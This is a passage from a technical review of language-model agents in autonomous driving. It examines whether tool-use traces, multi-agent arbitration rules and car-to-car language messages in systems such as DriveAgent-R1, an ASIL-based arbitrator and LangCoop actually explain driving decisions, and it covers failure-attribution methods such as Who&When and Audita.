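*H₀* holds the initial text and the front image. *Tₖ* is the model's thought at step *k*, *Iₖ* is the new image the tool returns, and ⊕ means concatenation. In the truck scene, *T₁* might be "The truck hides part of the lane, so zoom in on its right edge". *I₁* would be the enlarged crop, and *T₂* might be "A cyclist is waiting behind the truck".

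This history keeps everything added to it. If *T₁* misdescribes the scene, the mistake is still there when the model writes its plan, and so is a correct early reading that a later thought contradicts. Someone who saves the images and thoughts in order has nearly everything needed to rerun the decision. They can look at the crop themselves, but only the next thought shows how the model interpreted it. Agent-Driver's tools returned text, so there was less room for their output to differ from what a reader sees.

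The four tools are:

- *Retrieve View* fetches an image from any of the car's cameras, either current or from the last five seconds (one image per second).
- *RoI Inspection* enlarges a chosen region, using a higher-resolution copy of the image. RoI stands for region of interest.
- *Depth Estimation* turns an image into a map of estimated distances.
- *3D Object Detection* finds objects that the model names in words and estimates their position, size and orientation.

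The zoom matters because the model receives each image at no more than 259,200 pixels, about 720 by 360. A distant traffic light may cover so few pixels that its colour is lost. To test whether the extra detail helps or whether directing the model's attention is enough, Zheng and colleagues told the model in text mode to pay close attention to the vehicles and traffic lights in the centre of the image. Its accuracy over the four actions rose from 43.29% to 43.83%. With the zoom tool it rose to 44.65%. Accuracy on the first action was 45.27% without either, 46.72% with the instruction and 48.81% with the zoom tool. The zoom therefore seems to supply something that the instruction cannot, although the differences over the full sequence are small.

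### A reward for tools that improve the plan

DriveAgent-R1 also first learned to reason by imitation, from 4,000 examples. A much larger model, with 72 billion parameters, received the recorded driver's actions and wrote reasoning that led to them, and another model scored the logic. The examples therefore explain decisions that were already known, and nothing in the process connects the written reasoning to the driver's actual reasons. Half the examples came from simple scenes that a small model could handle without tools, and half from scenes where tools helped the large model.

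Reinforcement learning followed in two stages. In the first, Zheng and colleagues forced half of the responses into each mode, so that the model would not give up on the weaker mode early. In the second, the model chose for itself, and the reward was

total = accuracy + format + tool reward

with the tool reward applying only in tool mode:

tool reward = (accuracy of this response − average accuracy of the text-only responses) − 0.125 × number of calls

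The accuracy term compares the planned sequence with the recorded one, with a weight of 0.7 on speed and 0.3 on direction. The penalty of 0.125 per call is set so that tools are only worthwhile if they correct at least one action. One corrected action out of four is worth 0.25, which is divided by the two calls in a typical response. Zheng and colleagues also cap the tool reward, for instance between −0.2 and 0.2, and set it to zero when a group has no text-only response to compare with.

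The table shows four responses to the truck scene, with invented accuracies. It leaves out the format term, which is the same for all four. The two text-only responses average 0.55.

| Response | Calls | Accuracy | Tool reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0 | 0.50 | none | 0.50 |
| Text only | 0 | 0.60 | none | 0.60 |
| Zoom in on the truck's edge | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.55 − 0.125 = 0.125 | 0.925 |
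| Zoom, side view and depth map | 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.55 − 0.375 = −0.125 | 0.675 |

The average total is 0.675. GRPO therefore makes the response with one call more likely and both text-only responses less likely, and it leaves the probability of the response with three calls about the same. The two tool-using responses planned equally well, but the extra calls lowered the three-call response's total to about the average.

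A negative tool reward does not always discourage tool use. Suppose a response with one call had an accuracy of 0.65. Its tool reward would be 0.65 − 0.55 − 0.125 = −0.025, but its total of 0.625 would still beat both text-only responses, because the gain in accuracy counts in both the accuracy term and the tool reward. A tool-mode response outscores the average text-only response once its accuracy gain exceeds 0.0625 per call, half the intended penalty of 0.125.

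This is a better incentive than AgentThink's reward for well-integrated calls, because tool calls earn more reward on average only if they improve the plan. But the model samples its responses at random, so any single response that used a tool may have been more accurate by luck. Tool mode might also help by giving the model more reasoning steps, regardless of what the images contain. Zheng and colleagues could have checked this with a tool that returns an uninformative image, but they report no such control.

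### What access to tools changed

Zheng and colleagues tested the system open-loop on 1,500 samples from Drive-Internal, their own collection of unusual and difficult scenes. They measured accuracy as agreement with the meta-actions derived from the recorded drive, averaged over the four steps. A plan one level more cautious than the recording gets partial credit of 0.5, and a plan two levels more cautious gets 0.2.

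| Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 24.98 | 22.63 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.84 | 24.98 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 38.80 | 39.61 |
| GPT-5 | 47.19 | 47.97 |
| DriveAgent-R1 | 43.29 | 45.42 |

Three licensed drivers averaged 49.29% when given the same front image, speed and navigation command, with each judging a third of the samples. Since people match the recorded driver only about half the time, many of the "errors" are presumably reasonable plans that the driver didn't choose.

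Tools lowered the scores of small models that had not been trained to use them. On 2,000 nuScenes samples, the 3-billion-parameter model again lost about two points, though the 7-billion-parameter model gained 1.22. DriveAgent-R1 gained 2.67 points on the same samples, from 44.43% to 47.10%. Using tools well evidently requires either a large model or training in tool use. The 2.13-point gain on Drive-Internal is modest, and Zheng and colleagues give no error margins for it.

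The model scored 45.42% when it chose its own mode and 44.97% when the testers forced it to use tools every time, so the freedom to choose added less than half a percentage point. It picked the mode that scored better on a given sample in 68.52% of cases, up from 45.00% after the imitation stage. Because it picked the wrong mode in the other 31% or so, a trace with no tool call doesn't show that the front image was enough.

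Letting the model choose whether to use tools also saves time. On an Nvidia H20, a data-centre processor, a response took 6.74 seconds on average, compared with 7.91 seconds when the model always used tools and 8.50 seconds for a version that always received all six camera views. At 30 km/h, the car in the truck scene would travel 56 metres in 6.74 seconds, more than twice the 25 metres between it and the truck.

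Meta-actions still have to be converted into a trajectory. In a further test on nuScenes, Zheng and colleagues attached a small network that produces waypoints for the next three seconds, and its average distance from the human path was 0.28 metres. They conclude that the meta-actions were the decisive factor, but the network also received image features and the car's own motion, and they report no results without the meta-actions. The network may have relied little on the meta-actions, in which case the reasoning would explain the meta-actions but not the trajectory.

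Outsiders cannot easily reproduce this work. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they had to leave DriveAgent-R1 out of their comparison because its developers had not fully released the trained model and test materials.

### Removing the images

To show that DriveAgent-R1's plans depend on its camera images, Zheng and colleagues removed the images and measured how much performance dropped. They ran the same test on two "passive" models that had similar training but no tools. One received the front view and the other received all six views.

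| Model | With images (%) | Without images (%) | Loss in points | Relative loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive, front view | 42.70 | 39.64 | 3.06 | 7.2 |
| Passive, six views | 43.10 | 39.01 | 4.09 | 9.5 |
| DriveAgent-R1, Retrieve View only | 44.39 | 38.78 | 5.61 | 12.6 |
| DriveAgent-R1, all tools | 45.42 | 38.24 | 7.18 | 15.8 |

Models that can do more to gather images lose more performance when they have no images. Zheng and colleagues take this as confirmation that DriveAgent-R1's decisions are "genuinely" based on visual evidence instead of shortcuts in the text. Removing the images is a real intervention, and it does show that DriveAgent-R1 relies on images more than the passive models do.

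The test provides much less evidence about the tools, because it doesn't separate the front image from the crops and views that the tools return. In text mode, where the model had the front image but no tools, it scored 43.29%. This suggests that about five of the seven lost points come from the front image and two from the tools. The split is rough, because the model wasn't trained to work without its usual images, and some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information.

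Without camera images, DriveAgent-R1 still scores 38.24%, which is 84% of its accuracy with them. It then has only the speed, the navigation command and whatever it learned about how people usually drive. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 24.98% with the front image, so DriveAgent-R1 keeps roughly two thirds of its improvement over that model even without images. Many scenes in a recorded drive are predictable in this way. For example, a car at a steady speed with an instruction to go straight will usually keep going straight.

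So even when a trace shows that the model zoomed in, cropped the image and wrote a sentence about the crop, the model might have produced the same plan from the car's speed alone. As with Agent-Driver's ablations, an average over the whole test set cannot identify which plans these are.

### When new evidence overrides a correct reading

A case in the appendix to the DriveAgent-R1 paper shows more clearly than the averages how the model uses tool results. As the car approaches a complicated junction, the model correctly identifies its traffic light as green. It then retrieves the front-right view to check the junction, and that image contains a red pedestrian signal. The model mistakes this signal for its own light, abandons its first reading and plans to stop.

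Zheng and colleagues call this over-reliance on new visual evidence. They trace it to the model's weak grasp of road layouts and traffic rules, and propose training it on scenes with conflicting cues. As the formula for the history shows, the correct reading is still in *H* when the wrong one arrives, so the two conflict, and the model follows the more recent one.

The tool result very probably changed the plan. The model had a reason to proceed, the side view was the only new input, and the plan then matched a misreading of that view. But nobody reran the case without the tool call, so the model might have planned to stop anyway. In this example, an investigator could use the trace to find the step that went wrong, because it shows the early statement, the retrieved image and the later statement.

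Using a tool can also lead to a dangerous plan even if every tool result is correct. In another example, a white car cuts in ahead. When forced into tool mode, the model ran the 3D detector on a traffic sign and planned to keep its speed. When allowed to choose, it stayed in text mode and planned to slow down.

### Different rewards, different calls

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *OmniDrive-R1*, gave their model a single tool, a zoom, and no outside detectors. When the model zooms in, it writes a label for what it expects to find. CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a piece of text, then compares the crop with the label. The reward for a response with *E* calls is

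*s₁* + λ*s₂* + λ²*s₃* + … + λ^(*E*−1)*s_E*

where *sₜ* is the similarity for call *t* and λ is a factor that makes later calls worth less. With similarities of 0.3 and λ = 0.5 (both invented), three calls would earn 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.075 = 0.525. Unlike in DriveAgent-R1, an extra call brings in less and less but never costs anything, provided the crop resembles its label. A separate bonus for using the tool applies only if the final answer is correct.

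This reward makes a crop labelled "traffic light" more likely to contain a traffic light, which helps readers who rely on the labels. It would probably not have prevented the mistake at the junction, because a red pedestrian signal also matches the label "traffic light". Zhang and colleagues used this reward only in the first of two training stages. In the second, on driving questions, they rewarded only accuracy and format. OmniDrive-R1 answered 73.62% of the multiple-choice questions in DriveLMM-o1 correctly, about two percentage points more than AgentThink.

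By contrast, the system that Chen and colleagues built has 27 tool functions, 20 of which they describe as the core set in their experiments. It also has a short-term memory of the scene and a long-term memory of lessons from past scenes. It scored 79.09% on the same questions. It takes a median of 35 seconds per question, which is far too slow for driving, and Chen and colleagues recommend it for offline work such as labelling data.

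When its detector finds nothing, the system treats the result as inconclusive and not as evidence that the object is absent, which is a practice worth copying. In the truck scene, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 might return nothing because it assigns the cyclist a confidence of only 0.4. A model that reads the empty result as "no cyclist" would then have a tool call to back up a false statement, and its trace would look better supported than if it had never searched. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the model's reasoning treats empty results as inconclusive.

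Their reward is a good example of why a call alone means little:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right answer, tool used, memory cited | 0.7 |
| Right answer, tool used, memory not cited | 0.5 |
| Wrong answer, tool used | 0.2 |
| Right answer, no tool | 0 |
| Wrong answer, no tool | 0 |

Chen and colleagues deliberately reward a wrong answer with a tool call more than a right answer without one. The model fails many questions early in training, and if only correct answers were rewarded, it would learn nothing about tools from those questions. Rewarding correct answers without tools would also encourage it to skip the tools. Chen and colleagues add that the model can't exploit the reward by calling tools endlessly, since seven calls earn no more than one, and that a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one if both used a tool.

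These are sensible reasons for training the model this way, but the resulting model calls a tool in all but 0.5% of its answers. DriveAgent-R1's training penalizes calls, so a call there is at least weak evidence that tools tend to help in such scenes, whereas a call by this model mostly reflects the reward. Its citations of the memory also mostly reflect the reward. The reasoning counts as citing the memory only if it contains at least two concrete phrases from the scene description or past experience, so the model can earn the extra 0.2 whether or not the memory affected the answer.

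Removing both memories lowered accuracy from 79.09% to 72.16%, which is decent evidence that the memories help on average. Chen and colleagues report no matching test without the tools. They openly say that the model that wrote the training examples knew the right answers in advance, so each example is "an *explanation* of a known answer". They also excluded the tools' actual outputs from what the trained model learns to predict, which makes invented results less likely than in AgentThink's training.

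### Testing whether a plan uses a tool's result

The direct test is to replace a tool's result with a wrong one and see whether the plan changes. Qian and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues report no experiments that do this. Their experiments switch tools on and off, remove images or compare training methods, all of which change more than the content of one result.

Numerical answers allow a partial check, without any intervention, of whether a model used its tool's result. In two examples from Chen and colleagues, the true distances to an object were 13.26 and 7.57 metres, and their localisation tool gave 13.9 and 8.8. If a model answers 8.8 metres, it probably used the tool's result, because an estimate from the image would be unlikely to have the same error. A meta-action such as "decelerate" can't be checked this way, because many different tool results would lead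 to it.

DriveAgent-R1's design suits the full test. Suppose the model zooms in on a distant red light and plans to stop. A tester could save the history up to that point, replace the crop with one in which the same light is green, and let the model continue. Because its responses vary, the tester would have to repeat each version many times. The numbers here are invented:

| What the tool returns | What happens to the later thoughts | Plans to stop, out of 100 |
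|---|---|---|
| Original crop, red light | Model writes them anew | 90 |
| Another photo of the red light | Model writes them anew | 88 |
| Same crop with a green light | Model writes them anew | 35 |
| Same crop with a green light | Tester keeps "The light is red" | 84 |

The second row, a control, shows that an irrelevant change to the crop has little effect. The third shows that the colour in the crop has a large effect. In the fourth, the crop is green but the text still describes a red light, and the model nearly always stops, so most of the crop's influence must pass through the sentence the model wrote about it. That would help interpretability, because people can read the sentence. If the fourth row had stayed near 35, the image would be affecting the plan without going through the text. Researchers have tested other driving models by editing their reasoning text.

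If swapping the crop had no effect on the plan, the model may not have used the crop at all. But the front image may have shown the red light clearly enough that the model was right to disregard a crop that contradicted it. At the junction with the pedestrian signal, giving the new image less weight would have produced the better plan. A tester has to know what the other inputs contained before deciding whether a plan that ignores a false tool result is a failure of explanation or good driving.

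## Several agents in one car: DriveAgent and an arbitrator that ranks agents by safety level

In Agent-Driver and DriveAgent-R1, one language model gathers the evidence and makes the plan. Other systems divide this work among several agents in the same car. A trace then contains a message from each agent, and explaining the car's behaviour requires finding out which messages affected the final command. This can take a line of arithmetic or a long series of tests, depending on how the system combines the messages.

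### DriveAgent: one agent per question

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DriveAgent*, use data from cameras, lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses), GPS and an inertial measurement unit (which senses the car's own acceleration and rotation). Their agents work in four stages:

| Agents | Question | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive analysis | What happened, and when? | Critical events at moments that a filter has selected |
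| Lidar agent and vision agent | What condition are the vehicles in, and how are they moving? | An assessment based on both sensors |
| Environmental reasoning and causal analysis | What changed around the car, and why? | An explanation of the change |
| Decision | What is most urgent? | A proposed manoeuvre |

In the scene with the stopped truck, the lidar agent might report a solid object 25 metres ahead and the vision agent a delivery truck. If only one of them reported something, a reader could see the disagreement in the trace. But later agents can't explain a moment that the filter leaves out, because they never receive it.

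Hou and colleagues measured DriveAgent's detection and reasoning accuracy on recorded routes, but DriveAgent did not control a car, even in simulation. Good accuracy at each stage does not show whether the decision agent used what the earlier agents wrote.

### A fixed rule for combining the agents

*Multi-Agent Orchestration with the Common-Sense Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Azarafza, Ehteshami Bejnordi and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype from August 2026 in which ordinary code makes the final decision. The prototype runs in the driving simulator CARLA. Four agents receive the same description of the scene and work in parallel, and an arbitrator combines their recommendations according to each agent's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL).

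ASILs come from ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics. They run from A to D, with D requiring the strictest development and testing. Engineers set the level by how badly a failure could injure people, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily the driver could keep control. Azarafza and colleagues instead use the levels to rank advice. They describe the priorities as design assumptions and report no certification.

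- The *safety agent* (D) estimates the risk of a collision and checks traffic rules.
- The *situation agent* (C) checks whether the weather, light, road and traffic are within the conditions the system can handle.
- The *planning agent* (B) chooses a target speed and turns.
- The *behaviour agent* (A) looks after comfort, for example by keeping the steering smooth.

None of the agents is a language model. Claude wrote driving rules in advance, and about 100 of them now run in the safety agent. GPT-5.2 suggested changes to a steering controller's training. Keeping language models out of the moving car avoids their delays and the risk that they hallucinate while it is driving.

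Each recommendation contains a target speed, a steering offset, a stop command if needed, a suggested driving mode and a confidence *c*. The arbitrator gives each agent the weight

*w* = base weight × ASIL multiplier × *c* × *b*

where *b* is 1.3 for an agent that wins a conflict and 1 otherwise. A veto takes priority over the weights. If a level C or D agent recommends stopping with a confidence above a threshold, the car stops immediately, whatever the other agents recommend.

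### One conflict, worked through

Suppose the car is pulling out around the truck at 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres per second, when the cyclist rides into its path 12 metres ahead. The time to collision is 12 / 8.3, or about 1.4 seconds. The safety agent classes anything below 1.5 seconds as an emergency. In the table, the recommendations and confidences are invented, and the other numbers come from the paper. The weights omit *b*.

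| Agent | Recommendation | Confidence | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (D) | Stop | 0.90 | 2.5 × 2.0 × 0.90 = 4.50 |
| Situation (C) | Slow to 15 km/h | 0.80 | 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.80 = 1.80 |
| Planning (B) | Pass on the left at 30 km/h | 0.90 | 1.2 × 1.2 × 0.90 = 1.30 |
| Behaviour (A) | Hold 30 km/h, steer smoothly | 0.95 | 0.8 × 1.0 × 0.95 = 0.76 |

The paper does not give the veto threshold. If it is 0.7, the safety agent's 0.90 exceeds it and the final command is to stop. The veto and the safety agent's recommendation explain that command exactly. Anyone with the log can recompute it and see that changing the planning agent's recommendation would have made no difference.

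Without a veto, the explanation is less complete, because Azarafza and colleagues give the formula for the weights but not for combining the speeds. An outsider would need the code to know how the arbitrator sets the final speed. Suppose the safety agent had recommended 10 km/h instead of a stop. If the arbitrator chooses the speed with the highest weight, the car slows to 10 km/h. If it averages the speeds by weight, including the safety agent's bonus, the result is about 15 km/h.

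An agent at a lower safety level can also outweigh one at a higher level. At full confidence, the situation agent has a weight of 2.25. The safety agent's weight falls below that if its own confidence is under 0.45, which could easily happen with a half-hidden cyclist.

### Reasons inside the agents

The arbitrator's rule explains why "stop" won, but the safety agent's stated reason for recommending it could still be wrong. Its distance reading might have come from the corner of the truck, in which case "cyclist ahead" would be a plausible explanation even though the cyclist had nothing to do with the stop.

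One published example has this kind of uncertainty. The car is following another vehicle too closely, which triggers a rule to slow down, but the reasoning links the command to a different rule about an approaching storm. The storm may have added to the slowing, or the short distance may have been enough. Running the same scene in clear weather would help to separate the two causes, but Azarafza and colleagues report no such test.

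Readable formulas do let a reader look for faults without running the system. The safety agent calculates an overall risk, capped at 1:

risk = 0.5 × collision risk + 0.1 × sensor faults + 0.2 × perception limits + 0.15 at a red light + 0.1 at a junction

The car drives normally at an overall risk of up to 0.4 and in a degraded mode from there to 0.7. If an obstacle comes within the emergency braking distance, the agent raises the collision risk to at least 0.9. At 0.9, on an otherwise clear street with working sensors, the overall risk would be 0.45, so the car would drive in degraded mode. A safe stop requires a collision risk *above* 0.9. In the published version, an obstacle within emergency braking distance therefore doesn't trigger a stop by itself, although a short time to collision or one of the driving rules still might. The running code may differ, but an investigator would know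 which line to check.

The experiments don't test the arbitrator. They compare four versions of the controller that steers through curves, three of which followed advice from GPT-5.2. Over the last 200 training runs, the final version had a median lane error of 0.063, compared with 0.073 to 0.078 for the others. Azarafza and colleagues conclude that the reasoning layer was particularly important in bad conditions. They support this with example scenes, but don't report how often the agents disagreed, how often the veto applied or how many collisions it prevented.

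### A final agent that writes a summary

If a language model made the final decision, as in DriveAgent, it might read the same four recommendations and write "Stopping because a cyclist is crossing". The command would be the same, but no formula would connect it to the recommendations. To find out which recommendations affected the command, a tester would have to change them repeatedly and check whether the command changed.

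Removing one message at a time may also be misleading if the same information appears elsewhere, as with the truck in Agent-Driver's input. Four messages can be removed in 15 combinations, and longer pipelines have far more.

A language model has an advantage in situations that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. A veto that forces an immediate stop will stop the car even on a railway crossing, where a good decision-maker might drive clear first. The fixed rule makes this bad decision easy for an investigator to explain, but that does little to protect the passengers.

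### Adding time to the messages

So far the agents have dealt with a single moment, but driving decisions follow on from one another. Gado, Goba and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompts to Pavement Through Time*, tested whether agents plan better if their messages include information about the recent past. One agent describes a camera image in words. Another drafts a plan, a critic looks for mistakes, and a refiner revises the plan until the critic accepts it or the system reaches a limit. The three versions differ in what else the planning agents receive:

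- The *Static* planner uses only the current description.
- The *Sentinel* planner adds an agent that compares the current description with the previous plan. It outputs 1 if they still fit together and 0 if they don't, with a written reason.
- The *Synthesizer* planner adds an agent that turns several past descriptions and plans into a short story of the drive so far.

The test used about 1,300 videos from BDD-X, a dataset introduced in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018). Gado and colleagues compared the generated plans with the dataset's human-written descriptions of what the car does and why. BERTScore measures similarity in meaning. The next three rows come from a model that classifies one text as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither.

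| Score for the plans | Static | Sentinel | Synthesizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.840 |
| Follows | 0.096 | 0.082 | 0.098 |
| Contradicts | 0.055 | 0.014 | 0.070 |
| Neither | 0.849 | 0.904 | 0.832 |
| Generation time (seconds) | 21.0 | 33.4 | 40.7 |

None of the differences in meaning or logic was statistically significant. Gado and colleagues partly attribute this to the human descriptions, which leave out much of the scene, and to the scoring, which treats each plan separately and would miss a bad transition between two good ones. The large "neither" values support this explanation. In one example, a person described the car as moving forward slowly because it could not go faster, while the model planned to keep a steady speed and be ready to change lanes when a bus moved, so the two could be describing the same manoeuvre or different ones.

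The test also used only four frames from the first two seconds of each video, so it provides little evidence about whether a longer memory would help the planners. Gado and colleagues argue that some of the Sentinel's plans were better than the human descriptions because they anticipated hazards, but they support this only with selected examples. They removed the part that turns plans into driving behaviour, so they tested nothing in closed loop.

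The Sentinel's 0 or 1 is the most useful addition for inspection, because an inspector could flip it and see whether the plan changes. The Synthesizer's summary is harder to use. Gado and colleagues found that summarising too much history sometimes made plans worse, and an inspector can only find what a summary left out if the log also keeps the original descriptions.

### Finding the agent responsible for a failure

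After a crash, an investigator would want to know which agent made the mistake and when. Researchers call this problem failure attribution and have worked on it mainly for agents that answer questions and use software. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a collection of 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems on tasks such as finding information on the web.

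Its labels identify the *decisive error*. Let *Z* be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run τ, correct what agent *i* did at step *t*, and let the later steps follow from the correction. If the new run τ′ succeeds, so that

*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ′) = 0

then the error was decisive. If a run has several decisive errors, the label goes to the earliest.

Suppose that in the truck scene a detection agent misses the cyclist at step 1, a situation agent reports a clear left lane at step 2, and a planning agent pulls out at step 3. Correcting either step 1 or step 3 would prevent the collision. Who&When's definition selects step 1, but an engineer might prefer to fix a planner that overtakes when it cannot see past a truck.

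Three experts labelled Who&When by spending about 84 hours reading the logs and judging what a correction would have changed. They didn't rerun the systems, even though the definition describes an intervention, so a method's accuracy on Who&When measures agreement with careful human judgement. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them.

Zhang and colleagues had language models find the error by reading the whole log at once, by going through it step by step, or by repeatedly halving it and choosing the half that contained the error. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) compared these and later methods in *CoLFA*. Their own method works backwards from the final result, following handovers between agents and recurring numbers or phrases. It then gives a language model the relevant steps in detail and a short overview of the rest.

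| Method | Test | Correct agent (%) | Correct step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best results in 2025 | Who&When | 53.5 | 14.2 |
| Whole log at once, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Who&When | 65.8 | 28.3 |
| CoLFA, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Who&When | 69.6 | 46.2 |
| CoLFA, GLM-5.3-Flash | LongRCA | 52.3 | 23.6 |

Naming the agent is easier than naming the step because an agent usually acts several times in one run. The 2025 figures average tests with and without the correct answer to the task, whereas Luo and colleagues always supplied the answer on Who&When, which may explain some of the improvement. The two Claude results are a fairer comparison and suggest that selecting and organising the evidence raised step accuracy by about 18 points.

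LongRCA is closer to what an investigator would face, because its logs average 156 steps and Luo and colleagues did not supply the correct answers. Four driving agents each sending ten messages a second would produce a log that long in about four seconds. With a step accuracy of 23.6%, the method can suggest where to look first, but its answer is poor evidence of which agent was at fault. Some failures also have no single right answer. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in a newer version of Who&When have several acceptable answers.

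### Audita: testing causes by replay

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) uses causal tests instead of searching for one culprit. Each agent signs its messages, cites the earlier messages it acted on and states the effect it intends. The record makes later tampering detectable.

Audita first discards messages whose effects never reached the outcome. If the arbitrator vetoed the planning agent's "pass on the left" and another vehicle then hit the stopped car from behind, Audita would discard the planning agent's message because the car never acted on it.

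It then looks for the smallest set of messages *X* that would have prevented the outcome if they had been different. Sometimes this works only if certain other messages, *W*, keep the values they had. Each message in *X* receives the grade

responsibility = 1 / (number of messages in *X* + number in *W*)

Suppose a planner pulls out if either of two agents reports a clear lane, and both wrongly do so, causing a collision. Changing one message would not prevent the collision, so a test that changes one message at a time would identify neither agent as a cause. Changing both messages would prevent it, so *X* contains both, *W* is empty, and each agent has a responsibility of 1/2. Before reporting a cause, Audita reruns the events with the change to confirm that the risk falls.

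A missing message can also count as a cause if an agent had a duty to send it. Audita calls an agent culpable only if it both contributed to the outcome and breached a duty, judged by its own messages and the information it had received. A safety agent with a duty to order a stop at 1.4 seconds would breach that duty by not sending the order only if an input had mentioned the cyclist.

Du and Chen tested Audita on language-model agents that solve maths problems and on simulated robot accidents in a factory-like facility. Its responsibility scores on the maths problems had a total error of 0.16 without access to the correct answers, compared with 0.59 for a language model that read the log and named a culprit. It made no errors on the simulated accidents. Audita assigned no blame in 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, but the language models did so every time, even though the prompt offered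 "NONE" as an answer.

The correct answers in these tests follow the same definition of responsibility that Audita uses, so the results mainly show that Audita applies the definition properly, not that the definition assigns blame sensibly. When Du and Chen changed the duties but not the causal facts, the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. A carmaker that wrote its own list of duties could therefore influence the verdict before any accident happened.

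Audita also loses its advantage when it cannot rerun the events. On Who&When, which contains only logs, a reduced version identified the right agent in 40.8% of cases, slightly less often than the language models it was compared with, and the right step in 32.1%.

Zhang and colleagues, Luo and colleagues, and Du and Chen did not test their methods on driving. The ASIL arbitrator would be a good place to start, because its rule is ordinary code that an investigator could rerun on four saved recommendations. This would show which recommendation produced the command. To find out whether another command would have prevented the crash, the investigator would also need to simulate the street, including the cyclist's reaction.

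## Messages between cars: LangCoop, CoopReflect and SafeCoop

Agents in the same car share its sensors, which barely detect the cyclist in the truck scene. An oncoming car may have a clear view of the cyclist and could send a warning. It could also share its planned actions, which sensors can't measure.

In several recent systems, language models write these messages in English. This makes them easy to read, but a reader still needs to know whether a message is correct, whether the receiving car used it, and whether it reflects what the sending car was about to do. The systems below are research prototypes that their developers tested in driving simulators.

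### Images, features and sentences

Cars can send each other raw sensor data, learned features (the internal numbers of a neural network) or plain language. *LangCoop* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports the sizes of the image and the longer text.

| Message | Size | What a person can read in it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 43.1 KB for one compressed camera image | What was in view, but not how the sender interpreted it or what it will do |
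| Learned features | Usually smaller than the raw data, depending on the network | Nothing |
| Plain language | 1.8 KB in LangCoop, under 0.3 KB in CoopReflect | Whatever objects, intentions and reasons the sender's model put into words |

Features are also hard to share between cars from different manufacturers, because a network can only use features in the form it has learned. *LLM-Assisted Coalition Formation for Cooperative Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes V2V-LLM, in which one central language model reasons over features from several cars. An inspector could read that model's answer, but not what each car contributed to it.

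A list of detected objects is also compact and human-readable, but it would normally show only that a cyclist is there. A sentence can add that the cyclist seems about to cross.

### An early dialogue at a junction

*AGENTSCODRIVER* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) ran GPT-3.5 in each of several cars in HighwayEnv, a simple traffic simulator. After choosing a manoeuvre, the model decided whether to communicate. If so, it called another language model as a tool to write the message. Three-car runs succeeded 75% of the time with messages and 45% without. Five-car runs succeeded 70% of the time with messages and 40% without.

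In a printed example, a car turning right sends its speed and asks another car to keep a safe distance. The second car repeats the message in its reasoning and slows down. The message seems to have caused the braking, but the second car might have slowed without it, because it had already noted in the same reasoning, from its own observations, that the first car was in the junction.

The second car then replies that it will decelerate "since you are turning right". The message writer receives the scene, the earlier messages and the previous actions, but Hu and colleagues don't list the reasoning among its inputs. The reply may therefore give a reason inferred from those inputs rather than the one that led the car to slow.

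### LangCoop: from a camera image to a message, and back to control

In LangCoop, a vision-language model looks at the front camera image and answers four prompts in turn. It describes the scene, then the objects that matter, then where the car has to go next, and finally what the car intends to do and why. The system packs the answers together with the car's position, speed and acceleration. In the truck scene, the oncoming car might send this (the content is illustrative):

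| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Vehicle data | Position, speed 30 km/h, acceleration 0 |
| Scene | "Two-lane street. A truck has stopped in the opposite lane." |
| Objects | "Cyclist 12 m ahead and 4 m to my left, about to cross." |
| Goal | "Keep moving ahead." |
| Intention | "Slow down and let the cyclist cross." |

The receiving car adjusts the packet for its own position and the delay, adds its own four answers and gives everything to a vision-language model, which outputs the driving signal. Gao and colleagues tested three forms of output in CARLA, with two cars in each of 10 scenarios. Their driving score is the percentage of the route that a car completes, reduced for collisions, red-light violations and lane invasions.

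The two cars scored 5.0 and 1.3 when the model wrote waypoints, 33.1 and 48.8 when it wrote a speed and a turning curvature, and 33.7 and 18.1 when it set the steering, throttle and brake directly. Waypoints are the easiest of these outputs to check against a map, but the models, which had no driving training, wrote them badly. The main experiments therefore use speed and curvature.

The next comparison changed what the cars sent each other:

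| What the cars sent | Score, car 1 | Score, car 2 | Size (KB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.5 | 11.4 | 0 |
| Camera image | 15.3 | 31.3 | 43.1 |
| Text packet | 35.1 | 42.8 | 1.8 |
| Image and text packet | 33.1 | 48.8 | 44.9 |

The text helped more than the image did, although the sender's model had written much of the text from that image. Receivers evidently benefit from the sender's interpretation, or from data that the image lacks, such as speed and intention. The experiment can't show which, because it adds or removes the whole packet rather than individual fields. For the same reason, it can't show how much the warning about the cyclist or the statement "slow down" matters.

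The scores are also noisy. Across three experiments, cars running GPT-4o-mini without messages scored between 11.4 and 18.2. The gain from the text is much larger than this spread, but the difference between the last two rows means little with so few scenarios and no error margins.

How much a message helps also depends on the model that receives it. When GPT-4o-mini drove one car and Llama 3.2 the other, exchanging images and text raised the GPT-4o-mini car's score from 16.7 to 51.9. The Llama car's score rose only from 11.5 to 12.6, and its route completion fell from 51.0% to 40.1%.

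In one printed example, a car slows before a junction and sends "slow down" as its intention. The car behind had intended to continue, but slows after receiving the message. This is better evidence than the dialogue at the junction because it includes the following car's earlier intention. However, the following car might have slowed because it saw the car ahead slowing.

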